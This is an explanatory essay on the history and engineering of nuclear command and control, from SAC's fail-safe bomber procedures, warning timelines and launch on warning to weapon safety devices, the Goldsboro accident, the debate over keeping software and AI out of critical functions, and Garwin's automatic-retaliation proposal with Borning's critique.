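# Can automated systems make nuclear weapons fail-safe? Computer control, human control and the limits of both

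## What fail-safe means and how a warning becomes a decision

Nuclear command and control is the set of sensors, computers, communication links, people and procedures through which a state holds back its nuclear weapons or orders their use. The weapons must never go off by accident, by mistake or without authorization. They must also be ready to fire at a few minutes' notice, because an intercontinental missile takes only about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States. States added computers to cope with that speed, and people have argued ever since about whether they make nuclear war by mistake more or less likely. The debate was most intense in the 1980s, when both superpowers were fielding more accurate missiles and the US Strategic Defense Initiative, or Star Wars, proposed to shoot missiles down under computer control.

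### The fail-safe principle

A device is fail-safe if the failure of a part leaves the whole in a harmless state. On a train, for example, air pressure in a pipe holds the brakes off the wheels. If the pipe bursts or a carriage breaks away, the pressure drops and the brakes close, without anyone having to notice the fault or react to it. Time's *Fail Safe*, a magazine explainer from the first years of the missile age, describes another railway example, the dead man's throttle. A driver who dies at the controls lets go of a pedal or lever, and the train makes an emergency stop. In both cases the designers assumed that a part that can fail will fail, and decided in advance what should happen when it does.

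The term "fail-safe" was first applied to nuclear weapons in connection with bombers. After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US long-range bomber force, expected about 15 minutes' warning of an attack. Its aircraft risked being destroyed on the ground if they didn't take off within that time, but the warning might be false. The U.S. Air Force's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, written in 1958 for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describes a procedure in which crews would take off on an alert and fly towards their targets, but turn back at a fixed point unless they received a "go" word. In tests the word reached 95% of the aircraft. The chief of staff reported that on 1 March 1958 he had instructed SAC's commander to launch the alert force automatically under this procedure in a defence emergency.

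According to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, a crew that received the order had to check with its base, cross-check the message and the radio frequency to rule out a decoy, and then get a further order confirming the first before acting on it. General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called the arrangement foolproof. SAC called it "Positive Control", and a National Security Archive account of a 1958 trial describes armed B-52s that stayed in their orbits as long as they received no go-code.

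The scheme handled lost communications well, because a bomber went home if its radio died or an attack destroyed headquarters. It offered less protection against a false "go" message, where safety depended on the codes and cross-checks rather than on the default of turning back. The 95% figure means that one aircraft in twenty did not receive its message. That would have been harmless in a false alarm, but in a real war one bomber in twenty would have turned back from its target.

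The scheme could not work for missiles because, in the words of the U.S. Air Force memorandum, they "could not be turned back". A bomber crew could take off to escape destruction and leave the decision to attack for later, but launching a missile to save it from destruction also meant attacking.

### Weapon, warning and decision

Designers can try to make three things fail-safe: the weapon, the warning system and the decision to launch. The idea suits the weapon best, because a bomb has an obvious harmless state, which is inert. Designers can make most faults leave it in that state by using sensors and coded locks that block detonation unless the right conditions are present.

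A warning system has no such resting state. It can signal an attack that is not happening or miss one that is, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. US warning satellites watch for the heat of rocket engines. Two US senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that other events in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar heat. Sensors sensitive enough to detect every launch will also pick up many of these events. A system that stopped sending signals whenever a component broke would never start a war by itself, but it would leave the country without warning, possibly during an attack.

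The default is not to launch, which is harmless in a false alarm. But planners who rely on deterrence do not consider a command system safe if it goes silent when damaged. The political scientist Feaver (2017), in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, argued in testimony to the US Senate that if an adversary believes a clever first strike would make the American arsenal unusable, it has a powerful incentive to strike first, and early, in any crisis. A command system with that weakness would "fail impotent, rather than merely fail safe". People who think no enemy could be confident of silencing every submarine will worry about this much less. Engineering cannot settle the disagreement because it is about what an enemy would believe and do.

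Feaver calls this double demand the always/never dilemma: the weapons should always work when a legitimate authority orders their use, and never otherwise. The physicist and later US defence secretary Carter (1985), in *The Command and Control of Nuclear War*, described the same pair as negative control ("Do not shoot until told") and positive control ("But respond reliably to authentic orders"). Measures that serve one demand often weaken the other. If a president authorises lower commanders in advance to fire, an enemy can no longer prevent retaliation by killing the president, but a frightened or confused officer may fire without cause. Arceneaux argues that delegating this authority early in a crisis makes the crisis less stable. Feaver concludes that no single balance is best and that governments have to keep adjusting it.

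### From detection to decision

If the Soviet Union had launched its land-based missiles at the United States in the mid-1980s, infrared satellites would have detected the burning engines within seconds. Computers would then have had to process the signal before it could serve as a warning, partly by comparing the heat pattern with those recorded from earlier Soviet launches. The result would have been available within minutes, according to the computer scientist Borning (1987) in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*.

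Four command posts received the satellite data directly, along with data from Pave Paws, a radar that watched for missiles fired from submarines. They were the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, SAC in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and that centre's alternate in Maryland. NORAD also sent the other three its own analysis of a submarine attack, so their duty officers had two separate displays to compare. Every other sensor reported only to NORAD, which passed on the results.

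Hart and Goldwater describe three levels of conference that a threatening or ambiguous signal could lead to. In a Missile Display Conference, the duty officers at the command posts looked at the data together until NORAD's commander judged whether North America faced a threat. There were more than 1,600 of these in 1979, nearly all of them routine. If the commander thought a threat possible, a Threat Assessment Conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and they began to protect the forces, for example by getting command aircraft off the ground. The senators counted four of these in 1979 and 1980. The last level was the Missile Attack Conference, in which the president would hear of an attack and have to respond. Nobody had ever convened one by October 1980.

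About 15 minutes into the flight, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a chain of radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain, would have detected the incoming missiles. Radar detects them this late because the warheads must first rise above the curve of the Earth, as PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* notes. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, while radar tracks a solid object. The rule that a warning must come from two such different kinds of sensor is called dual phenomenology. A single broken part or freak natural event is unlikely to cause a false alarm in both.

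*Defensive Watch* (1985), an article by a serving Air Force officer in Air & Space Forces Magazine, states that no significant action followed a satellite detection until a second source verified it, "except in cases of early, substantial single-source evidence". That exception is large, because in a mass attack the satellites alone would supply early and substantial evidence.

The president had to decide early enough for the Minuteman missiles to leave their silos and get clear before impact. A 1975 RAND Corporation study, among the declassified records collected by the National Security Archive (2019), found that the missiles would reach high altitude "about seven minutes" after the president's decision. With impact at minute 30, the president had to decide by minute 23. Waiting for the radars at minute 15 left at most eight minutes, minus the time taken by the conference and the briefing.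 A separate National Security Archive posting puts satellite warning at 25 to 30 minutes, which leaves 18 to 23 after subtracting the same seven, so waiting for the radars used up more than half of the president's time.

Missiles based near their targets left less time for a decision. Carter estimated that a submarine just off the American coast could hit an air base within 10 minutes of firing. Submarine missiles of that period could destroy bombers, radars and command posts, though they were less accurate than the silo-destroying missiles that planners feared most. A strike at minute 10 could also kill the president before he could give an order at minute 23. Soviet leaders had the same problem with the Pershing II, which NATO deployed in Western Europe in the 1980s and which could reach its targets in the Soviet Union in 12 minutes or less. Specialists disputed whether it could reach the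 command centres around Moscow. Borning points out that submarines in the Arctic Ocean had been able to strike the Soviet Union on short notice since the 1960s, but the combination of short flight time and great accuracy was new in the 1980s.

### Launch on warning and its alternatives

Launch on warning means firing back when sensors report an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded. Riding out an attack means absorbing it and firing back only after explosions have confirmed it. A third term, launch under attack, has no settled meaning. During the Cold War, the Joint Chiefs defined it the same way as launch on warning. Other writers use it only for a launch that waits for firmer confirmation, either from redundant sensors or from the first detonations. Unless the launch waits for a detonation, launch under attack, like launch on warning, means relying on sensor data to fire missiles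 that cannot be recalled.

That prospect worried officials early. Around 1960, a planning study for the US National Security Council questioned whether American doctrine would ever permit such a launch, and considered it essential not to fire on a false warning. The obvious alternative was to ride out an attack, as long as enough missiles would survive it. In the 1960s enough probably would have, because hardened silos can withstand a near miss and early missiles were very inaccurate.

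Missiles then became more accurate. Engineers measure accuracy as circular error probable, the radius of the circle around a target within which half the warheads should fall. Borning collects figures reported in the 1980s, which put the old American Titan II at 1,300 metres and a version of the Minuteman III at 280. Soviet missiles had improved from about 1,400 metres to 350. The Pershing II compared live radar images of the ground with a stored map as it descended, and its reported figure was 30 metres. Missiles with several warheads increased the danger to silos, because one missile could now threaten several of them. *Insuring Survivability* (1980) quotes a warning from Harold Brown, then US defence secretary, that within a year or two the Soviet Union could put most American silos at risk with a relatively small part of its land-based force.

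A planner whose missiles sit in known places can respond to this threat by firing them before the enemy's arrive, so that the attacking warheads explode on empty silos. Carter described the resulting mood as "use 'em or lose 'em". The pressure was greater on the Soviet side, which kept a higher proportion of its warheads on land. But it was never irresistible, because submarines at sea and bombers in the air did not become more vulnerable as missiles grew more accurate. The American difficulty arose largely from a doctrine that each of the three arms should be able to retaliate. The Congressional Research Service (1981) set out nine proposals for dealing with vulnerable silos, including launching on warning and relying only on bombers and submarines.

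Launch under attack entered the US war plan in the late 1970s, though American officials were never comfortable with it. In 1979 William Odom, an officer on the White House national security staff, advised cancelling it, partly because he did not trust the warning systems and partly because the American missiles would land on "empty Soviet silos". His advice was not followed. According to another critique from the Carter administration, a president could decide in a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". Under Reagan's directive on the subject, the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but it would keep Soviet planners uncertain. In *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, Davis (2019), who had worked on nuclear policy in the Pentagon, calls launch under attack the operational default of the Cold War, "despite policymaker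 intentions".

The option to launch on warning outlived the Cold War. Winnefeld (2019), a retired US admiral, explains it as a way to respond before an attack destroys most of the nuclear forces, their command system and even the president. In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020), a former Minuteman launch officer, was still urging the United States to remove launch on warning from the president's options. The National Security Archive reads Vladimir Putin's public remarks in October 2018 as strongly suggesting that Russia has a similar posture. Neither policy compels a leader to fire, and a study by IDA, a US defence research institute, notes that a president can always choose to wait and gather more information.

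People who have studied this timetable have reached very different conclusions. Weapon engineers have concentrated on making the bomb itself unable to detonate by accident. Some strategists would have machines order the retaliation, so that no enemy could hope to prevent it. Many software specialists reply that nobody can trust programs that have never run in the war they were designed for. Others worry about what happens when two systems that each work correctly monitor and react to each other. Some insist that a person must decide, whatever the machines do. Others see the danger as political and don't expect any device to remove it.

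## The case for engineered safety inside the weapon

No nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident, although bombers carrying them have crashed, caught fire and broken up in the air. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, counts 32 American accidents. He is an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which is responsible for the safety of American nuclear weapons as complete systems.

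This record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each of the 32 accidents had carried a 9% chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been about a 5% chance that none of them caused one. In several of the early accidents, the bombs did not have their nuclear cores installed. The stronger argument for engineering is that designers can explain, part by part, why a modern weapon should not detonate in a crash or a fire.

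### From removable cores to sealed weapons

In early American bombs, the nuclear core was a separate capsule, which the crew usually inserted during flight. Until then, an accident could set off the bomb's conventional explosive but could not cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s, the United States moved to "sealed-pit" weapons, which leave the factory with the nuclear material already inside. They were quicker to use and easier to maintain, and they could go on missiles, where nobody can insert a core in flight. But switches now had to provide the safety that physical separation had provided.

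In a sealed weapon, a shell of high explosive surrounds the nuclear core. To produce a full nuclear explosion, the shell has to squeeze the core evenly from all sides. A crash or fire is more likely to set off the explosive at a single point. Engineers call a weapon one-point safe if a detonation starting at one point has less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear explosion.

An accident near Palomares, Spain, in 1966 illustrates this property. A B-52 collided with its tanker, and the conventional explosive in two of its bombs went off when they hit the ground, but there was no nuclear explosion. The blasts scattered radioactive material, and the United States removed about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation.

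One-point safety doesn't help if the weapon's own electrical system fires the explosive as designed. The switches were meant to prevent that, and an accident in 1961 showed how weak they were.

### The Goldsboro accident

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 on airborne alert lost part of a wing and broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three of the eight crew members died. The plane was carrying two four-megaton Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, and the survivors said all the switches were in the safe position when they bailed out. Sandia's *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (1961) lists the state of the recovered parts.

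As the aircraft tore apart, a lanyard running from the cockpit pulled out the bombs' safety pins. The first bomb's arming rods slid free as it fell, as they would have in a deliberate release. Its generator operated and its low-voltage battery fired. The parachute opened, the timer ran through its full cycle, a pressure-sensitive arming switch closed, and the high-voltage battery fired. The bomb did not detonate because one switch, the low-voltage arm/safe switch, was still set to "safe". Investigators found the bomb upright, with its nose 18 inches into the ground and its parachute in the trees.

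The second bomb's parachute did not open, and the bomb hit the ground after its timer had run for only 12 to 15 seconds, before the high-voltage battery could fire. When investigators dug up its arm/safe switch, the indicator read "arm". They took the switch apart, found severe internal damage, and concluded that the electrical contacts had never moved to the armed position.

According to the accident report, the safety features of both bombs had behaved normally. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer who reviewed the case in 1969, was much less satisfied. In a memo described in Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, he counted four safety mechanisms on the first bomb and found that the break-up and fall had damaged or activated three of them. That left "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch". Jones added that bombs had flown with this switch enabled several times because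 of shorted wires or human error. The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina* quotes his conclusion that the bomb "did not possess adequate safety for the airborne alert role".

Robert McNamara, the defence secretary at the time, later said that an explosion had been averted "by the slightest margin of chance". The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), which records the remark, credits a switch called the T-249 with preventing the explosion. In the accident report, however, the T-249 is the control box in the bomber's cockpit, and a separate switch inside the bomb, the MC-772, prevented the detonation.

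Both judgements of the accident are partly right. The last safeguard worked, which is the reason for having several. But the others offered little protection because they were all meant to detect that the bomb had left the aircraft and was falling, and an accidental fall looks much like a deliberate one.

### The standards of 1968

Officials had already tried to decide how much risk was acceptable. One early Defense Department study assumed the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters, so it recommended a maximum yearly chance of one in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 for atomic bombs. By the late 1960s, Weaver writes, agencies were using figures that could not be compared. Only some of the figures were calculated on the assumption that an accident had already happened, and it was often unclear whether a figure applied to one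 weapon or to all of them.

Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the Defense Department with the Atomic Energy Commission, set a common standard in a letter of 14 March 1968. In normal storage and operation, the chance that faulty components would cause a nuclear detonation before the weapon received its arming signal must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In abnormal conditions, such as a fire, a crash or a lightning strike, it must not exceed one in a million per accident, though the weapon need not work afterward. Any nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT counts as a detonation.

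For an arsenal of 10,000 weapons that each last about 30 years, the first limit allows a total risk of about one in three million a year. American weapons had about one accident a year between 1950 and 1980. At that rate, the second limit allows a risk of about one in a million a year if each accident involves one weapon. A 1987 Sandia history, which the National Security Archive summarises, states the goal in much the same way, as a yearly risk of no more than one in a million for an arsenal of 10,000 weapons or more.

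Nobody can confirm such figures by direct testing. Wolfgang estimates that checking a one-in-a-million part would take tens or hundreds of thousands of samples, more than the laboratories would ever build for the weapons themselves. Engineers instead place several safety devices in series and multiply their chances of failure. Three devices that each fail once in a thousand times give:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

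Designers assume that an accident will disable one of the three safeguards. With the remaining two, the chance of a nuclear detonation is one in a million, the limit for abnormal conditions.

The multiplication is valid only if the devices fail independently. Suppose one accident in 10,000 produces heat or shock that defeats both remaining devices. The risk of losing both is then at least one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit, however good each device is. Goldsboro was a failure of this kind. Weaver acknowledges that independence becomes harder to achieve as a design becomes more complex.

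### Strong links and weak links

A new safety group at Sandia began to study how weapon parts behaved in severe accidents, and the results shocked its engineers. Circuit boards melted and made unintended connections. Wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and an impact or a stray current could force switches closed. The engineers could not predict what ordinary parts would do in every accident, so they designed a few special parts whose behaviour they could predict. They called the approach Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety.

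Engineered safety begins with a metal barrier that keeps electricity from any source away from the parts that fire the weapon. A mechanical switch called a strong link controls whether arming signals can pass through this barrier. Many older switches turned on when they received 28 volts of direct current, which the aircraft also supplied, so a short circuit could operate them. According to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), the Sandia engineer Robert Peurifoy proposed switches in 1966 that would respond only to a special signal.

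Engineers choose a complex pattern for the "unique signal" so that accidents and natural events are extremely unlikely to produce it. The weapon does not store the pattern and receives it only when the crew deliberately arms the weapon. If the strong link receives a wrong pattern, it locks permanently in the safe position.

Even a strong link will eventually give way in a fire. Designers therefore add a weak link, a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that fails at a much lower temperature. By the time the strong links soften, the weak link has melted and the weapon cannot detonate. Wolfgang compares the pair to a steel combination lock and an ice cream bar in the same fire. Designers must make sure that the weak link always fails first in this "thermal race".

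A train brake that closes when its air pipe bursts works on the same principle. No sensor has to detect the fire and nobody has to react to it. It can also work in accidents nobody foresaw. In 1964, for example, a bomber carrying five nuclear weapons had an accident on an icy runway in Indiana that exposed the weapons to extreme cold and then intense heat, a combination their designers had not anticipated.

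The one-in-a-billion figure is therefore an inference from the design, tests of its parts and the assumption that those parts fail independently, rather than an observed frequency. A senior weapons-laboratory safety official quoted by the National Security Archive (2022) wrote that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

### Locks against unauthorised use

Strong links protect against accidents, but a person with the right equipment could send the correct signal on purpose. The permissive action link, a coded lock, is meant to prevent this by keeping anyone who has the weapon from arming it without a code held by higher authority. The United States developed these locks for nuclear weapons it kept overseas, when allied forces were about to train with those weapons. A Sandia report of October 1961 recommended coded controls and a rule that nobody should have access to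 a weapon alone.

Safety reviewers also found ways around existing controls. On the Polaris A-3 submarine missile, a knowledgeable crew member could have caused a launch by tampering with the metal shields around the launch circuits. The Navy had to spend millions of dollars on changes. Army launch exercises for the Pershing II ran a computerised countdown to one second before take-off, and Stevens formally objected that someone might exploit this to launch a missile. The Army responded by adding a device to the missile's first stage that needed a coded signal.

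The Navy had a simpler safeguard for some of its other weapons, a removable part that the local commander kept until the decision to fire. The Navy considered this safeguard intolerable for submarine-launched missiles because it would have made them slower to use.

### The Drell panel and the slow adoption of safety devices

Any safety switch may stick and turn the weapon into a dud in wartime. The Army raised this objection when Sandia proposed more switches for missile warheads in the late 1950s. Sandia's engineers also weakened their case by calling the devices "goofproofers", to which Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

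Almost every weapon in the stockpile of the 1970s needed some alteration to meet the new standards in full, though Walske had written in his letter that he expected them to add nothing to the time or cost of developing weapons. In 1974 a Sandia vice president, Glenn Fowler, warned the government that it should refit or retire seven types of air-delivered weapon. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission responded with "mostly delaying actions", according to Stevens, whom the National Security Archive quotes. Some defence officials became angry when Sandia's engineers showed them burned and crushed weapon parts.

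When a House Armed Services Committee panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell reported on the arsenal in 1990, only half the weapons in the stockpile had the enhanced safety system, more than twenty years after it was first recommended. *Nuclear weapon safety*, a summary of the panel's findings, adds that engineers still lacked the data for a credible safety analysis of some weapons. The panel recommended the enhanced system for every weapon. For bombs and cruise missiles launched from aircraft, it also recommended fire-resistant cores and a less sensitive explosive, to reduce the danger of scattering plutonium. By the end of that year Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, had permanently banned loading one nuclear missile, the SRAM, on alert bombers in peacetime.

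Wolfgang wrote in 2012 that all modern weapons in the US stockpile followed the new principles. He and Weaver both worked for the laboratory that developed the system, so they are not independent judges of it. But participants in a 2012 workshop held by the American Association for the Advancement of Science and the Union of Concerned Scientists were also generally not very worried about the safety of existing warheads, and considered command and control and cyber security much greater concerns. Most weapons received the system years after the engineers had a workable design, mainly because of cost, military priorities and official reluctance.

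### Leveson's case for simple hardware

In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson (2019) treats the weapon's safety record almost as an argument against adding technology to the rest of nuclear command and control. Leveson, an MIT professor who has worked on the safety of complex systems for about 40 years, attributes the record to simple mechanical devices that engineers could assure to a very high standard. The designers also kept software out of the parts that prevent accidental detonation.

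Her argument depends on how engineers show that something is safe. Calculations like the one behind the one-in-a-billion figure treat failures as random events in separate parts. That describes a metal switch reasonably well, but software does not wear out or break at random. It carries out its instructions every time, including any that are wrong for the situation.

A system can also fail when every part meets its specification, so making the parts more reliable does not always prevent accidents. Leveson's example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded during descent. Its designers knew the legs would do this. Following its specification, the software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air, causing it to crash.

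Leveson concludes that critical nuclear systems should use hardware instead of software wherever engineers can assure the hardware better. She would exclude AI altogether, because she sees no way to establish adequate trust in it now or in the foreseeable future.

She accepts that good software is possible. The Space Shuttle's flight software had very few errors, which she attributes to detailed planning, strict testing and close control by NASA. She also concedes that keeping software out of critical functions "will not be possible going forward". For those functions, she advises removing all unnecessary complexity and analysing how the remaining parts interact.

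In 2005 the US Missile Defense Agency used a method of this kind, which grew out of Leveson's work, on its missile interceptor system. A published example, based on a fictional system because the real one is secret, describes a short interval in which a command meant for a test could reach a live launcher even though no component had failed. The example is good evidence that the method finds faults that a search for broken parts would miss, but it cannot show how many faults remain. Leveson thinks highly of the method, but she invented it, so her opinion is not independent.

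### Authorised mistakes and fail-safe reviews

None of these devices can stop a mistaken order that comes from the proper authority. Wolfgang describes the aim as preventing every detonation except one that results from "a declared launch by the US President". If a president orders an attack because of a false warning, the crew has the right codes and sends the right signal, and the strong links let it through as designed.

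Weaver proposes redesigning parts of command and control to include more fail-safe features, as long as they do not interfere with legitimate messages. This condition is hard to meet because of the always/never dilemma.

Fail-safe reviews are independent, periodic examinations of whether nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States carried out one in the early 1990s, and Congress later ordered another. A review at that time could examine which weapons still lacked strong links, who could obtain the codes, and whether crews followed the procedures. A later one could also examine the software and networks that carry warnings and orders, including their exposure to intruders.

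In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for reviews that cover AI in every nuclear-armed country. The organisation argues that keeping a human in charge of the launch decision is not enough, because AI may already have shaped the intelligence, the targeting and the interpretation of a warning that person relies on. It also doubts whether reviewers can still assume that systems behave largely as designed and that adequate tests exist for them.

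Its evidence for such uses comes largely from conventional wars, in Ukraine and Iran, and it acknowledges that governments have only a limited understanding of the risks in their nuclear systems. A review could begin by finding out which assessments that reach a president depend on AI, and whether officers would have the time and means to check them against another source.

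## The case for automatic retaliation

Automatic retaliation is a counterstrike that machines order, wholly or largely, under conditions fixed in advance. People often call it a dead hand, because it could act for leaders who were already dead. Its supporters argue that striking first benefits an attacker only if it stops the victim from hitting back, either by destroying the missiles or by destroying the people and communication links that would order them to fire. On this view, the attacker gains nothing if the missiles will fire anyway.

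The communication links to the missiles were easier to destroy than the missiles themselves. According to *Command and Control* (1980), a special issue of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) newsletter, one Soviet warhead could have put the Pentagon and Washington out of action, along with all 16 of the president's civilian successors. Another, exploded about 300 miles above Chicago, would have sent an electromagnetic pulse across the country and might have disabled flying command posts. Submarines at sea would have survived, but an order might not have reached them. FAS wanted sturdier communications rather than automatic launch, but it expected a country that was losing its links to use the last working channel to let its commanders fire at will.

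Time was also short. A 1981 Pentagon report, described by the National Security Archive, considered an attack in which submarine missiles would hit the command system 3.5 minutes after the first missile broke the surface. No combination of equipment and procedures could assess the warning, obtain a decision and send the order that quickly. Better computers can speed up the assessment and the sending, but leaders have to settle part of the decision beforehand to make it faster.

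### Garwin's fifty missiles

Richard Garwin, an American physicist and defence consultant, published a detailed scheme of this kind at the end of the 1970s. As Borning describes it, the United States would enable the system only if its submarines had become vulnerable. Several infrared satellites would watch for Soviet launches. If they detected any, American leaders would have to decide only whether a massive attack was under way. If they decided it was, the response would follow a fixed plan. About 50 Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads each, would launch unarmed, and the warheads would arm only if they received a coded command in flight.

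The warheads would not explode without the coded command, which gave the missiles something like the fail-safe default of the SAC bombers. An enemy could exploit this default by jamming or destroying the transmitter. Garwin also discussed launching the missiles already armed, either with a command that could disarm them or with no way to disarm them. Both alternatives make retaliation more certain and a mistake harder to undo.

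He limited the number to about 50 because the warning might be false, in which case the United States would not want to have armed the missiles or used up its whole land-based force.

In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Garwin, 1987* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1987), Garwin explained why he thought such a capability would make war less likely. The Soviet Union would have needed about 2,000 accurate warheads to destroy the thousand Minuteman silos, and would have wasted them if the missiles had been launched before the warheads arrived. Garwin hoped the Soviet Union had the same capability, because without it Soviet leaders might feel that they had to fire first in a crisis, instead of waiting in the knowledge that they could still retaliate.

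He called launch under attack a last resort that nobody should plan to rely on, and he would have preferred forces that did not need it. He also warned that if both sides had accurate missiles and no other means of retaliation, each would keep its missiles on a hair trigger, "waiting for the other to strike".

Garwin also made a moral argument, according to *'Launch On Warning'* (Schaefer, 1981), a hostile article in the magazine Science for the People. Missiles fired on warning would not be aimed at Soviet silos, which would presumably be empty by then, so the United States could not use the system to disarm the Soviet Union in a surprise attack. Garwin admitted that some risk of error would remain, but thought it worth taking. But the version most often discussed aimed the missiles at cities, so a mistaken launch would have killed huge numbers of civilians.

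The scheme was also cheap. One rival plan was to shuttle 200 MX missiles among 5,000 shelters on 8,000 miles of special roads, so that Soviet planners could not tell which shelters were occupied. The Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM ‘Window of Vulnerability’ Still Lingers* gives low cost as the main advantage of launch under attack and the danger of accidental launch as its main disadvantage.

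Some strategists objected to the policy for reasons other than accidents. A 1979 RAND report, quoted by Schaefer, said it would "give the Soviets control over when our ICBM force was used". The 1975 RAND study of launch times in the National Security Archive's collection recommended developing the technical capability so that no enemy could assume a disarming attack would work. But it advised against announcing the policy, and said the survival of the land-based missiles was not important enough to justify depending on it.

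### The chance of a random launch

Garwin answered the fear that stray radio signals might fire the missiles with a calculation. A code of 20 decimal digits has 10²⁰ possible values. He expected less than one signal a year, from lightning or electrical noise, that a receiver might take for a code. To be cautious, he supposed that 1,000 arrived every minute:

1,000 × 60 × 24 × 365 ≈ 5.3 × 10⁸ signals a year

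5.3 × 10⁸ ÷ 10²⁰ ≈ 5.3 × 10⁻¹² accidental launches a year

That is about one chance in 190 billion each year. Garwin expressed the risk as lost life. The chance of a random launch over a 70-year lifetime is about 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, and each person killed by a launch at a random moment would lose about 35 years on average. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 0.4 seconds per person if everyone on Earth died. Garwin's own figure was less than 0.1 seconds, which is consistent with a war that killed no more than about a quarter of humanity. He also assumed that a launch would actually need two codes, which makes the chance far smaller still.

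### Borning's reply

Borning accepts the calculation as "correct in a narrow sense" but considers it very misleading because it ignores many other things that might go wrong. The most obvious is that leaders might believe a false warning and send the right code, in which case the code's length would offer no protection.

According to the National Security Archive, Lawrence Lynn, an analyst on the National Security Council staff, reported in 1969 that the new warning satellite might produce one false alarm a year. If one such alarm in a million persuaded leaders to fire, the yearly risk would be nearly 200,000 times Garwin's, and the average loss of life would rise from 0.4 seconds to about 21 hours. One in a million is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real figure, but that figure would have to be below about one in 190 billion for random codes to be the greater danger.

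The missiles can also malfunction. On 10 January 1984, a fault in a Minuteman III's guidance computer produced a message that the missile was entering its launch sequence by itself. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* recounts that security forces parked a truck on the silo lid. The officer in charge later denied there had been a real risk, but the Air Force had a procedure for such an event.

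Borning also objects that Garwin would abandon the rule of dual phenomenology to avoid waiting for radar. Several infrared satellites protect against one breaking down, but they might all misread the same source of heat. Other supporters of launch on warning had relied on the rule. Analysts at the defence contractor McDonnell Douglas, in a report since published by the National Security Archive, called the chance of matching false alarms from two entirely different systems "infinitesimal".

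Borning's third objection is that Soviet commanders who saw the 50 unarmed missiles coming might retaliate at once. They would have no evident way to tell that the warheads were unarmed, and little reason to believe an American assurance. The danger would be greater if the Soviet Union could also launch under attack, as Garwin hoped, because the ability that lets Soviet leaders wait in a crisis would also let them answer a harmless launch with a real one.

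Garwin was probably right that his scheme made the codes no easier to steal or imitate than they were under the existing arrangements. It also left leaders free to decide against launching, so its safety depended on whether they could recognise a false alarm within minutes, during a crisis, from one kind of sensor. Borning expected any country that adopted launch on warning to switch it on only during a crisis, which would bring a questionable system into use when the greatest caution was needed.

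### Launch on warning in practice

American forces prepared to launch on warning before the option formally entered the war plan. Blair, who served as a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974, told the National Security Archive that he practised it "a hundred times". The Air Force later proposed to demonstrate the capability by firing a Minuteman from California in response to data from a warning satellite, but the deputy defence secretary cancelled the test. When the option entered the plan on 1 October 1979, it used only Minuteman missiles. Planners added bombers and submarine missiles in the 1980s.

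General Ellis of Strategic Air Command told Congress that "launch on warning is an option we have and must maintain", because an enemy could never be sure that the United States would not use it. General Herres, who commanded NORAD, testified to the same effect, according to Borning. In 1983 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General John Vessey, told senators that MX missiles in silos would be vulnerable "only if we ride out the attack". When pressed, neither would say whether the United States was moving towards launch under attack.

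Blair went further in his own testimony, which Borning quotes. He said that declared doctrine was a poor guide to what the forces would do, and that the United States was "operationally geared for launch on warning" because it had little confidence in its ability to absorb an attack before retaliating. He thought the warning system was fairly tolerant of faults, but not enough to justify relying on it in this way.

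The generals had a motive to play up the option, since it could deter only if Soviet planners took it seriously. At a National Security Council meeting in 1975, Henry Kissinger and senior Pentagon officials wanted to keep Moscow uncertain. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, said it was "not to our disadvantage if we appear irrational". But Blair was criticising the practice and had no interest in making it look more credible. His testimony, together with the war plan and the exercises, is strong evidence that the option was real. Ellis had also told the defence secretary, in a letter of April 1979 reported by FAS, that the forces could carry out the options in the new strategy only by firing at the first sign of an attack or by attacking first.

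None of this was automatic retaliation, because someone with authority still had to give the order. A lawsuit in the 1980s claimed that the president would in practice have no time to give it. Even officials who favoured advanced military electronics disliked the idea of going further. William Perry, who had overseen Pentagon research under President Carter, said he could not discuss launch on warning "without breaking into tears", according to Schaefer.

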